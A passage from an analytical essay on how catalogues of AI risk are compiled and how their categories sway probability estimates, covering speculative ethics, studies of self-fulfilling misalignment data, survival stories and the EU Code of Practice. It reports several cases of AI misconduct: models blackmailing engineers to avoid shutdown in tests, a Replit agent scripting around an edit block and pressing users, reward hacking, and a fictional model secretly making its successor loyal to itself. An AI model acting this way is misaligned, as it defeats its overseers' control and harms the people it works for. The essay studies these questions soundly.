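Nordmann's criticism already covered AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI made a big assumption that could well be false, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann read this as moving from "we aren't certain" to "both are equally likely". That reading is harsh, since Bostrom concluded only that the possibility deserved consideration. But Nordmann was right that failing to prove something impossible is no evidence that it will happen.

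Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply Nordmann's criticism to existential risk from AI. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points and much talk of machines becoming conscious. One paper supposed that an AI would acquire motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Few papers discussed who owns the infrastructure, who profits from it or which institutions control it.

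Bareis and colleagues worry because speculative scenarios have reached legislators. A California bill, SB 1047, would have made companies responsible for harms from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The researchers want people to judge these futures by their plausibility, and to shift attention from the worst conceivable outcome to the present conditions it would require.

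Their review is better evidence about journals than about the whole debate. They searched two databases of peer-reviewed work in September 2024, and they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the subject. Much of the experimental work on AI behaviour appears on company blogs and as preprints, and a lot of it came out after that search. Many of the scenarios, such as a program copying itself to avoid deletion, could also happen and be dangerous without the machine being conscious.

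The evidence has also changed since then. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a study in which models from across the industry faced invented dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes a milder case outside the laboratory. An agent on the programming platform Replit edited a file it had been told not to edit, wrote a separate script to get round the block that followed, and then tried to persuade users to make the change for it.

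A few steps in the catastrophe scenarios are therefore no longer hypothetical. But the blackmail took place in a fictional scenario. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), said the exercise was meant to provide results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. That motive is a reason to ask how contrived the dilemmas were, though it doesn't make the result false. Each observation also covers only one step. A person who goes from "a model blackmailed an imaginary engineer" to "we must prepare for models that seize power" has skipped a series of further ifs, just as Nordmann's immortalists did.

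### What should admit a scenario to a catalogue

If plausibility determines which scenarios are listed, someone has to decide how plausible a scenario must be. Nordmann suggests separating physical possibility, meaning whatever the laws of nature allow, from technical possibility, meaning what people can build. The distinction is useful, but for most AI scenarios people disagree about what can be built.

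Betz, who defended value-free science by having scientists hedge their claims, has a scheme that suits catalogues better. In *What's the Worst Case?* (2010), he asked how scientists should predict what is possible when they can't give probabilities, with climate change as his main case. They face a dilemma. If they count only what they have shown to be possible, they will overlook disasters that nobody has yet modelled. If they count everything they haven't shown to be impossible, they will have to take seriously whatever anybody dreams up. Betz's way out is to stop treating "possible" as a single category and to separate three:

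- possibilities that somebody has shown to be consistent with what people know
- possibilities that somebody has ruled out, by showing that they conflict with what people know
- possibilities that somebody has put into words, without anyone having shown either thing

Here is how three AI scenarios would fall.

*An office assistant turns to blackmail.* A company gives an AI agent access to its email. The agent learns that an engineer plans to replace it, finds evidence of his affair, and threatens to reveal it. Companies do give agents such access, and models have made such threats in tests, so this scenario belongs in the first group. That doesn't show that such blackmail is common or that it would work.

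*An AI reads every secret message.* It becomes so intelligent that it can decipher any message from the intercepted text alone, whatever the method of encryption. A 1949 proof by Claude Shannon rules this out. If the sender uses a secret random key as long as the message, and uses it only once, the coded text reveals nothing about the contents except their length, so intelligence doesn't help. The proof doesn't rule out an AI that steals the keys or breaks the weaker methods that nearly everyone uses, so those scenarios belong in separate entries.

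In *AI 2027*, a story about the near future by AI Futures Project, a system called Agent-4 is given the job of designing Agent-5 and tries to make it loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. Nobody has found a contradiction in supposing that Agent-4 succeeds, that every later system inherits the same loyalty, and that people never regain control. But nobody has shown that a model could hide such work from the people checking it, or that the loyalty would survive several generations of training, so the scenario belongs with the possibilities that somebody has merely described.

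These labels don't rank scenarios by likelihood. Yampolskiy's very unlikely cosmic ray scenario meets much of the standard for the first group, since cosmic rays do flip bits in computer memory. Many people who worry about AI would consider the corrupted successor more likely. The labels also go out of date. Someone compiling the list in 2020 would have had to put the blackmailing assistant in the third group.

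That case is a good argument against admitting only the first group, because a warning is most useful before the event. But admitting everything in the third group would let in the alien radio signal and endless variations on it. A reasonable compromise is to admit a merely worded scenario if its author says which step lacks support and what finding would settle it. For Agent-4, one such finding would be whether auditors can detect a loyalty deliberately trained into a model. The entry would then remain explicitly conditional, which is most of what Nordmann asked for.

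### Readers who might act on the list

Some readers might carry out a listed scenario, as well as overrate it. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. Three of the kinds he distinguished matter for catalogues. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public, which helps a malicious person find the useful facts among all the others.

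Catalogues rarely contain dangerous data, but they are meant to draw attention, and attention has done harm in at least one documented case. In a 1999 memo that the journalist Alan Cullison recovered from an al-Qaeda computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Turchin and Denkenberger left items out of their grid with this sort of reader in mind. But omitting items also keeps them from defenders, who are the more numerous readers.

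In the last few years people have begun to worry that cataloguing AI risks could help bring them about, because language models learn from text that includes stories, papers and risk lists about AI systems that deceive and rebel. Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, hypothesised that models might learn from such text how AIs are expected to behave, and then behave that way. The forum post *Consider keeping your threat models private* concluded that publishing a description of a threat may make an AI more likely to carry it out.

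### What happens when models read about bad AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The models' training text differed in its coverage of AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, a filter removed most documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

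The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that the AI deceives people, grabs power or otherwise works against what they want. In one scenario, based on Agent-4, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and no invented documents matched them. This is how often each model chose the misaligned action:

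| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most AI content | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The result that should worry compilers is in the third row, and it is the weakest in the table. About 2,800 documents per question, written about the same situations as the test, raised bad choices by six percentage points, to 51 per cent, and made no difference to the textbook questions. A model picking at random between two options would choose the bad one half the time, so 51 per cent looks more like random choice than a preference for the bad option.

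The second row is stronger evidence for the hypothesis. Removing most of what people write about AI cut bad choices by 14 points on one set and 18 on the other. But the filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, including news and science fiction, so the result doesn't show how much the risk literature contributed. A catalogue would be a tiny part of that literature. If each of the MIT repository's 1,725 entries ran to 100 words, the invented documents about bad AIs would contain more than 20,000 times as much text.

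The models in the table had not yet had post-training, in which developers train a model to be helpful and refuse dangerous requests. Tice and colleagues gave all four the same post-training and tested them again. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, but they aren't sure. They had the resources for only one training run per condition, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent with real tools.

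OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on as many about badly behaved ones, and a third skipped this stage. All three were then trained to reason through mathematics and programming problems, without any safety training that might have hidden the effect. On the questions that Tice and colleagues had written, the models ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. The pattern did not hold on tests that look more like ordinary use. In conversation, the two models trained on the documents scored about the same on all but two tests, and on one of those the model trained on the bad examples behaved better. On tasks where the models acted as agents, the three averages did not differ significantly.

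OpenAI used far less of this text than Tice and colleagues had, and only late in training, so a larger amount might have had a stronger effect. The company also notes that the documents may have made the models better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make them look better behaved than they are.

An earlier experiment found a clearer effect, under conditions that favoured it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic's model Claude on invented documents about its own habits. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. Documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, without demonstrating it, could make Claude do it more or less often, depending on their content. However, these documents named Claude,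 so they were more specific to the model than a catalogue entry about "AI systems" in general. According to AI Futures Project, the effect also fell sharply after any later training that addressed the model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues described the work as preliminary.

The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers now believe the source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". OpenAI's results only partly support this. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs did worse on a blackmail test than the one trained on good examples, as expected if Anthropic's explanation is right, but no worse than the model trained on neither.

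AI Futures Project argues that none of this is a reason to stop writing scenarios, because one more adds very little to the text that models are trained on, and developers can remove such documents from the training data if the problem turns out to be serious. The group wrote *AI 2027* and so has an interest in the answer, but on present evidence it is mostly right about catalogues. It probably underrates the effect of pretraining, since the benefit of the good examples in Tice and colleagues' experiment survived later training. Those examples often described an AI that considered the harmful action and decided against it, so the model that made the fewest bad choices had been trained on a lot of text about what could go wrong.

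## How categories change probability estimates

A catalogue's headings can affect how probable its scenarios seem, even to a reader who gives no scenario extra weight for being listed. When people spread probability over a set of outcomes, their answers depend on how the outcomes are divided into categories, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to list scenarios now and leave the likelihood judgements to others, because the choice of headings influences those judgements.

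### A car that won't start

In the classic experiments, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a tree diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had seven branches: too little battery charge, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

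Other participants saw a pruned tree, which lacked the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Cars still break down for those reasons, so anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing cases into "all other problems". Students with the full tree put about 8 cases in that category and about 39 in the three branches missing from the pruned tree. Students with the pruned tree should therefore have put about 47 cases under "all other problems", but they put 14 there.

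Experienced mechanics did better, but their estimate for "all other problems" still rose by only about half as much as it should have. The comparison shows that the two trees led to inconsistent answers, but repair records would be needed to determine which answers were closer to the truth.

When Fischhoff and his co-authors also presented one branch as two, people assigned more cases to the two combined than others had assigned to the single branch. Adding detail under the existing branches made little difference. If the same holds for AI risks, adding a hundred entries under one of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains would change a reader's estimates less than turning one of those entries into a 25th subdomain.

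The pruning result has several possible explanations. People may forget causes that they don't see. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count a faulty ignition as one of the "other engine problems". Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate these explanations, partly by varying how credible the tree's cover story was. It is reasonable to trust a competent author, and readers have more reason to trust a government's list of AI risks than a diagram in a psychology experiment, which makes an omission from the government's list harder to notice.

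### Why unpacking a category raises its estimate

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published an explanation of the splitting effect in 1994, under the name support theory. They proposed that people judge the probability of descriptions, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the total support:

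*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

They also assumed that support can grow when somebody unpacks a description into its parts. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky extended this part of the theory in 1997. In their version, if A consists of A₁ and A₂,

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁ or *A*₂) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂)

Tversky and Koehler had treated the second step as an equality, so that support grew only when a description mentioned its parts.

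Suppose "loss of control" has a support of 1 for some reader and everything else has a support of 9, so she puts loss of control at 10 per cent. A second list splits this category into "sudden takeover" and "gradual loss of human influence". The first reminds her of a film and the second of an article about automated companies, so they get supports of 0.8 and 0.7. Together they have 1.5 out of 10.5, or about 14 per cent, although she has learned nothing new.

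In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students estimated a 58 per cent chance that a random death had a natural cause. Others estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 per cent.

The two inequalities also fit the car example. Adding detail to a branch is roughly like mentioning its parts under a single heading, which should raise support a little. Splitting the branch is roughly like giving each part its own heading, which should raise support more.

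A higher estimate can be a more accurate one. If a reader had never thought of gradual loss of control, her estimate was probably too low before she saw it listed, and reminding people of such possibilities is one of the main reasons to compile a catalogue. But the effect doesn't depend on whether readers needed reminding, so splitting a familiar risk into five familiar parts will probably raise readers' estimates of it too.

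### An even split as the starting point

Fox and Clemen (2005) argue in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that reminding people of possibilities can't fully explain why categories change their probability estimates. They propose that people typically start by giving every category the same probability, which they call the "ignorance prior", and then adjust too little towards what they actually believe.

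Fox and Clemen ran five studies. In the first two, they found partition dependence both for separate events and for continuous quantities, which an analyst has to divide into ranges before asking about them. In the third and fourth, people who knew more about a subject showed less of the bias. In the fifth, they found it among top experts in decision analysis, the field that teaches people how to elicit probabilities. They also showed that forgotten causes, unclear categories and participants' guesses about what the experimenter wanted could not fully explain the effect.

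A simple formula captures the idea. If there are *n* categories and a person believes that one of them has probability *b*, her stated estimate is

estimate = λ(1/*n*) + (1 − λ)*b*

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the even split. At λ = 0 she reports her belief, and at λ = 1 she only counts the categories. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* tests a similar model, which combines an event's support with a prior belief that all the categories are equally likely.

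For example, a hypothetical official believes that loss of control accounts for 10 per cent of the danger from AI. Her list has four categories: loss of control, misuse, accidents and everything else. An even split would give each 25 per cent. If she gives the even split a weight of 0.4 and her own belief a weight of 0.6, the formula puts her estimate for loss of control at 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 10 = 16 per cent.

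If the compiler splits loss of control into a sudden and a gradual version, she considers each 5 per cent likely. With five categories the even split is 20 per cent, so each version gets 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11 per cent. Together they come to 22 per cent, and the other three categories drop from 84 to 78 per cent, although her beliefs haven't changed. If the compiler had divided loss of control into ten equal versions, their total would have been about 37 per cent.

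The size of the effect depends on λ. An official who knew the subject better and had a λ of 0.1 would give 11.5 per cent for the single category and 13 per cent for the pair. The direction of the error depends on the official's beliefs. With a λ of 0.4, an official who thinks loss of control is 70 per cent of the danger will say 52 per cent on the list of four and 58 per cent on the list of five, so splitting the category brings her answer closer to her belief.

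The formula doesn't fully explain these answers. An even split over the pruned tree's four branches would have put 25 cars under "all other problems", but the students put only 14 there. No value of λ reproduces both that answer and the one from the full tree. People may not treat a catch-all category as a full member of the list, or they may have forgotten about ignition systems. Partition dependence and forgetting probably both contribute, and they can push the estimate for a catch-all category in opposite directions.

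### When only the wording changes

Categories can influence people's probability estimates even when a question only implies them. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some participants how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The questions mean the same thing, but people gave higher probabilities in response to the first wording.

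*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, by Ding and Feldman, repeated experiments that originally had small samples of 42 to 144 people each. The replication was a Registered Report, so reviewers assessed the plan before anyone collected data. Its 603 American participants each answered all the questions in one of the two wordings. The table gives their average estimates.

| Question | Even share, two-way wording | Even share, many-way wording | Estimate, two-way | Estimate, many-way |
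|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day of the week | 50% | 14% | 31.9% | 26.7% |
| Sports result | 50% | 14% | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| Best share among 30 | 50% | 3% | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| Hottest day is one of a set of five | 50% | 71% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| One of ten candidates gets a job | 50% | 10% | 59.9% | 47.5% |

All five differences are in the predicted direction. The fourth row is the most informative because its many-way wording has the higher even share and led to higher answers. If many-way wording just made people cautious, it would have lowered their answers.

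The effects were generally smaller than in 2003, though. For the set of five days, the standardised difference between the groups fell from 0.87 to 0.48. The sports question gave a clear result on one of two statistical tests, and the shares question gave a clear result on neither.

The experiment on choices also failed to replicate. In the 2003 original, 23 per cent of people chose the riskier of two options when its wording suggested a two-way split, compared with 11 per cent otherwise. In the replication the figures were 21 and 24 per cent, a difference in the opposite direction that could easily be chance. The choice closely resembled the question about shares, so the two failures may have a common cause. Unlike the new participants, the original ones had a chance of being paid according to their choice.

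Ding and Feldman consider the replication mostly successful, which is fair by the criterion they set in advance, support in at least three of the four studies. Their procedure may also have weakened the effect. They asked everybody for the probability that each event would happen and the probability that it would not, which could have suggested a two-way split to both groups. Many people also worked out the seven-way split for themselves. On the question about the hottest day, a third of those with the two-way wording answered within five percentage points of one in seven.

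For AI taxonomies, the failed choice experiment matters more than the failed shares question, because legislators and safety teams mostly make decisions and seldom state probabilities. Other experiments on choice have had mixed results. Ding and Feldman recount a study in which people offered sweets from three bowls tended to spread their choices over the bowls. One later team could not reproduce this result, and another could. These results are too mixed to predict whether an agency with 24 headings will spread its budget over all of them.

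### Categories in surveys of AI experts

In *Existential Risks from AI* (2021), Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among several scenarios. On average, the researchers gave:

- 16 per cent to a single system that rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over
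- 16 per cent to many systems that acquire arbitrary goals and seek influence
- 18 per cent to many systems that pursue measurable targets, such as fewer reported crimes, while people gradually lose control
- 26 per cent to war and misuse together
- 25 per cent to "other"

These shares are conditional on a catastrophe having happened. A researcher who puts the chance of any such catastrophe at 4 per cent would therefore give "other" scenarios an overall chance of about 1 per cent.

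Unlike the students with the pruned tree, the experts did not neglect the catch-all category, perhaps because they knew how short the list was. But some of the scenarios they described under "other" were variations on the named ones, so the 25 per cent overstates how much of the danger lay outside the list. This overlap also shows that the boundaries between categories were unclear, even to specialists.

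The survey had six categories, counting war and misuse separately, so an even split would have given each about 17 per cent. All three takeover scenarios were within 1.5 percentage points of that. One would expect this result if respondents had little idea how to rank the scenarios and fell back on the number of categories, but averaging experts with strong, opposing views could also produce it. The figures therefore don't show how much the format contributed, though a second survey with different headings could.

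The same bias may have affected the MIT survey of 24 risks, which used five levels of severity. An even split would put 20 per cent in the top level, "catastrophic", and the average estimates for that level were 12.8 to 21.5 per cent for the five highest-ranked risks. If an expert believed that a risk had a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 but gave the even split a weight of 0.4, she would report 8.6 per cent. Nobody has measured this weight, λ, for that panel, and 0.4 may be far too high for specialists, but even a weight of 0.1 would raise her estimate to almost 3 per cent. The bias is worst for rare catastrophes because their true probability is so far below an even share.

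### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) lists ways for humanity to survive, whereas most taxonomies of AI risk list ways for things to go wrong. It starts from a two-step argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either step fails, and each step can fail in two ways.

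- In a technical plateau, the science is too hard, and nobody manages to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt this because capabilities have grown with computing power, and because AI systems may help to improve their successors. They add that AI needn't be superintelligent to be dangerous if there are millions of human-level systems in charge of factories and weapons.
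- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would make AI more powerful. This requires rival countries and companies to agree that AI is a threat and then to forgo its benefits for thousands of years.
- In alignment, extremely powerful systems exist but don't have goals that lead them to destroy people. The obstacle is that humans and AI systems may compete for the same resources, and that human attempts to control the systems give them a reason for conflict.
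- In oversight, some systems do have such goals, and people reliably detect them and switch them off. But overseers and off-switches sometimes fail, and small risks add up over a long period.

Cappelen and colleagues use "survival" to mean that humanity avoids extinction, a population collapse lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They look ahead a few thousand years, so their figures are not directly comparable with a forecast for 2030.

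They picture the four stories as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, where disaster has to pass through every slice. The probability that AI destroys humanity, often written P(doom), is then a product:

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people. The columns for the four stories give each person's probability that the story succeeds, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

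| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The preprint describes this as the ratio between their chances of survival, but those are 34 and 99.99 per cent, which differ only by a factor of about three. Both comparisons are correct, so a writer can make the same disagreement look enormous by comparing chances of doom or modest by comparing chances of survival.

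Cappelen and colleagues conclude from such figures that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 per cent chance still has to be 75 per cent confident in alignment or oversight to keep P(doom) down to 5 per cent.

### How many layers, and how closely connected

The moderate optimist's 50 per cent is also the answer a person with no opinion would give to a yes-or-no question. Her P(doom) then depends on how many questions she answers, even though she knows equally little in each case. It is 25 per cent if she answers the two questions in the original argument, whether AI will become extremely powerful and whether it will then destroy humanity. It is 6.25 per cent if she answers four questions, one for each story, and 0.4 per cent if each story is divided in two and she answers eight.

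The way categories are divided has less effect on a better-informed person's estimates, because she can adjust them. If she divides "technical plateau" into "computing power runs out" and "training data runs out", she should give each a smaller chance than she gave the whole. The experiments suggest that most people won't lower their estimates enough.

Dependence between the layers matters about as much. The formula doesn't require the layers to be independent, since each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. But it is hard to estimate how likely oversight is to fail in a world where both plateaus and alignment have already failed, and people may instead answer the easier question of how likely oversight is to fail in general.

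Suppose that each of the four stories, taken alone, has a 50 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, P(doom) is 6.25 per cent. If a single cause makes either all four fail or none, P(doom) is 50 per cent. In an intermediate case, the first story might have a 50 per cent chance of failing, and the next three might have chances of 60, 70 and 80 per cent, each given that the earlier ones have failed. P(doom) would then be 16.8 per cent. There is good reason to expect some connection. Cappelen and colleagues point out that an AI in strategic conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to oversee. Rapid progress would also rule out a technical plateau and leave governments less time to agree on a ban. But one story's failure can also make another more likely to succeed, since more capable AI might cause the kind of accident that frightens governments into a ban.

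The length of time considered also affects the estimate, especially for oversight. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance each year that oversight failed disastrously, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand years would be 63 per cent. But if the annual risk started at 0.1 per cent and then fell by a hundredth of its value every year, the total chance would stay below 10 per cent over any period. Cappelen and colleagues expect danger to overtake safety repeatedly, often enough to destroy humanity eventually. That is possible, but the low rating for oversight depends heavily on this forecast about centuries of technology.

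### Who has to explain what

Cappelen and colleagues chose survival stories partly for rhetorical reasons. The natural response to a story about how AI might destroy humanity is to call it speculative. Asking how humanity will survive makes the sceptic supply a story instead, and that story may be just as speculative. They say openly that this puts the burden of proof on those who think the risk is small.

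The demand is partly fair because probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. A person who gives doom a 1 per cent chance is also giving survival a 99 per cent chance, even if she hasn't thought about it. It is reasonable to expect her to check that the 99 per cent makes sense.

But she doesn't have to divide it among these four stories. A person can doubt a forecast of war without knowing which diplomat will prevent it. The pruned-tree experiments suggest that people who see a list, whether of disasters or of ways to survive, will give too little weight to possibilities that aren't on it. Cappelen and colleagues treat several unusual possibilities, such as rival AI systems that hold each other in check, as special cases of alignment or oversight. They also allow for a category of "other survival stories" but leave the calculation to the reader. If the moderate optimist gives such stories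 a 25 per cent chance once the four have failed, her P(doom) falls from 6.25 to 4.7 per cent, just under the 5 per cent that Cappelen and colleagues treat as a reasonable minimum.

### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Multiplying probabilities can give a low result whether the calculation starts from survival or from disaster. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from disaster. It divides one route to catastrophe into six conditions, including that people can build the relevant systems by 2070, that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones, and that the dangerous ones disempower humanity. Carlsmith gave the six conditions probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would make the result 12 per cent.

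Breaking a scenario into a long chain of steps tends to make it look improbable, because people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain. Someone who never gives a step more than 99 per cent will put a hundred-step scenario at 37 per cent or less, even if it is bound to happen. A chain also covers only one route, and a disaster may still happen another way if a step fails. A sceptic can therefore lower an estimate without saying anything false, just by dividing the scenario into more steps.

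Adding up routes has the opposite fault. People are reluctant to call any single route nearly impossible, so a long enough list will produce a high total. If the routes overlap, the total also counts some catastrophes more than once. The chances of catastrophe for the MIT survey's five highest-ranked risks add up to almost 90 per cent. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 per cent. If the same catastrophe counts under all five headings (for example, an AI arms race in which one company gains enormous power and its model helps with a cyberattack), the chance could be as low as 21.5 per cent.

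All three totals are compatible with the experts' ratings. Adding the probabilities of all 18 risks that they rated at 10 per cent or more would give at least 180 per cent, which is impossible for a probability. The survey's designers did not add the ratings, but a campaigner or a journalist might, and the individual ratings would not show which total was right.

### What reduces the bias

Knowledge of the subject helps most reliably. Fox and Clemen's two studies support this, and *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* adds evidence from fault trees. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still didn't adjust completely for the missing branches. This is only moderately encouraging for AI, because people who know about cars have seen many that wouldn't start, and nobody has that kind of experience with AI catastrophes.

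Analysts can also try to calculate the even split's influence and subtract it. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* derives a correction from its model and reports preliminary evidence that the correction reduces partition dependence. The invented official's answers illustrate the general idea. She said 16 per cent when loss of control was one of four categories and 22 per cent when it was two of five. According to the formula, the even split contributed 25λ points to the first answer and 40λ to the second. The 6-point difference between the answers therefore equals 15λ, so λ is 0.4. Subtracting the even split's 10 points from the first answer leaves 6, and dividing by 1 − λ, or 0.6, recovers her belief of 10 per cent.

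A real respondent might remember her first answer and repeat it, or her λ might change with the list. The published method is for quantities such as prices, where an analyst can divide the range at any point, but scenarios have no such scale.

An easier precaution is to ask about the same risks under several sets of categories and compare the results. In the official's case, this would show that her answer changes with the categories. Averaging her answers wouldn't correct the error, because both lists lead her to give loss of control a larger share than she believes it has. The mean of 16 and 22 is 19, which is further from her belief than 16 was. Averaging helps only when some lists produce estimates that are too high and others too low, and an analyst who doesn't know the true belief can't tell whether they do.

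The formula also suggests choosing categories that are about equally likely. If a person gives each of four categories a 25 per cent chance, her beliefs already match the even split, and λ makes no difference. For AI, this would mean merging improbable scenarios and dividing probable ones until the categories were about equally likely. But a compiler would need a rough idea of how likely the scenarios are to do this, so she would have to judge some likelihoods before she finished the list.

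## How official lists steer what gets assessed

Partition dependence affects how likely people think the listed risks are. An official list can also determine which risks anyone estimates at all, because companies tend to test for what they have to report. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, and its successive drafts show how one such list changed and who objected.

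The Code is a voluntary way for AI companies to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and the Code's chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced of them. Regulators presume that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The independent experts who drafted the chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

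These companies must assess "systemic risks". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that can spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

### The required steps

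An online copy of the text, Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out four steps for companies to complete before they release a model:

1. Identify the systemic risks and write scenarios in which each of them happens.
2. Analyse each risk, including its probability and severity.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they aren't, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

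The order is close to that of ISO 31000. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies have to repeat the process until every identified risk is at an acceptable level.

Companies identify risks in two ways. They must include four named risks, whatever they think of them:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*: the model makes it easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident worse.
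- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power grids.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model enables somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

They must also look for further risks. They compile a long list based on the five kinds of harm in the Act's definition, drawing on examples that include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and concentration of power. They also consider past incidents and information from regulators. Then they examine the nature and sources of each risk on the list and keep the ones they consider systemic.

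Suppose a company's new model will help recruiters rank job applicants. Discrimination is among the examples, so it goes on the long list. The company must then consider whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. If it concludes that older models rank applicants just as unfairly, it can drop discrimination before anyone writes a scenario or runs a test. It could not drop cyber offence this way, even if it thought its model was useless to hackers.

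For each remaining risk, the company searches the literature and incident records, tests the model, uses the scenarios to work out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a phrase such as "probability: unlikely". The company also keeps monitoring the model after release.

The company then compares the results with criteria that it must have set at least two weeks before release. For the four named risks, these criteria must include measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. One such level might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if capability levels don't suit them. It must add a safety margin and may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

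Within a single company, listing mostly comes before judging. But the drafters had already judged the four named risks important enough for every company to assess, and a company has to decide whether any other risk is significant before it has analysed that risk properly.

### How discrimination lost its place

About 1,000 people and organisations took part in the drafting, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The list of risks that every signatory had to assess got shorter along the way:

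| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical to nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Mandatory |
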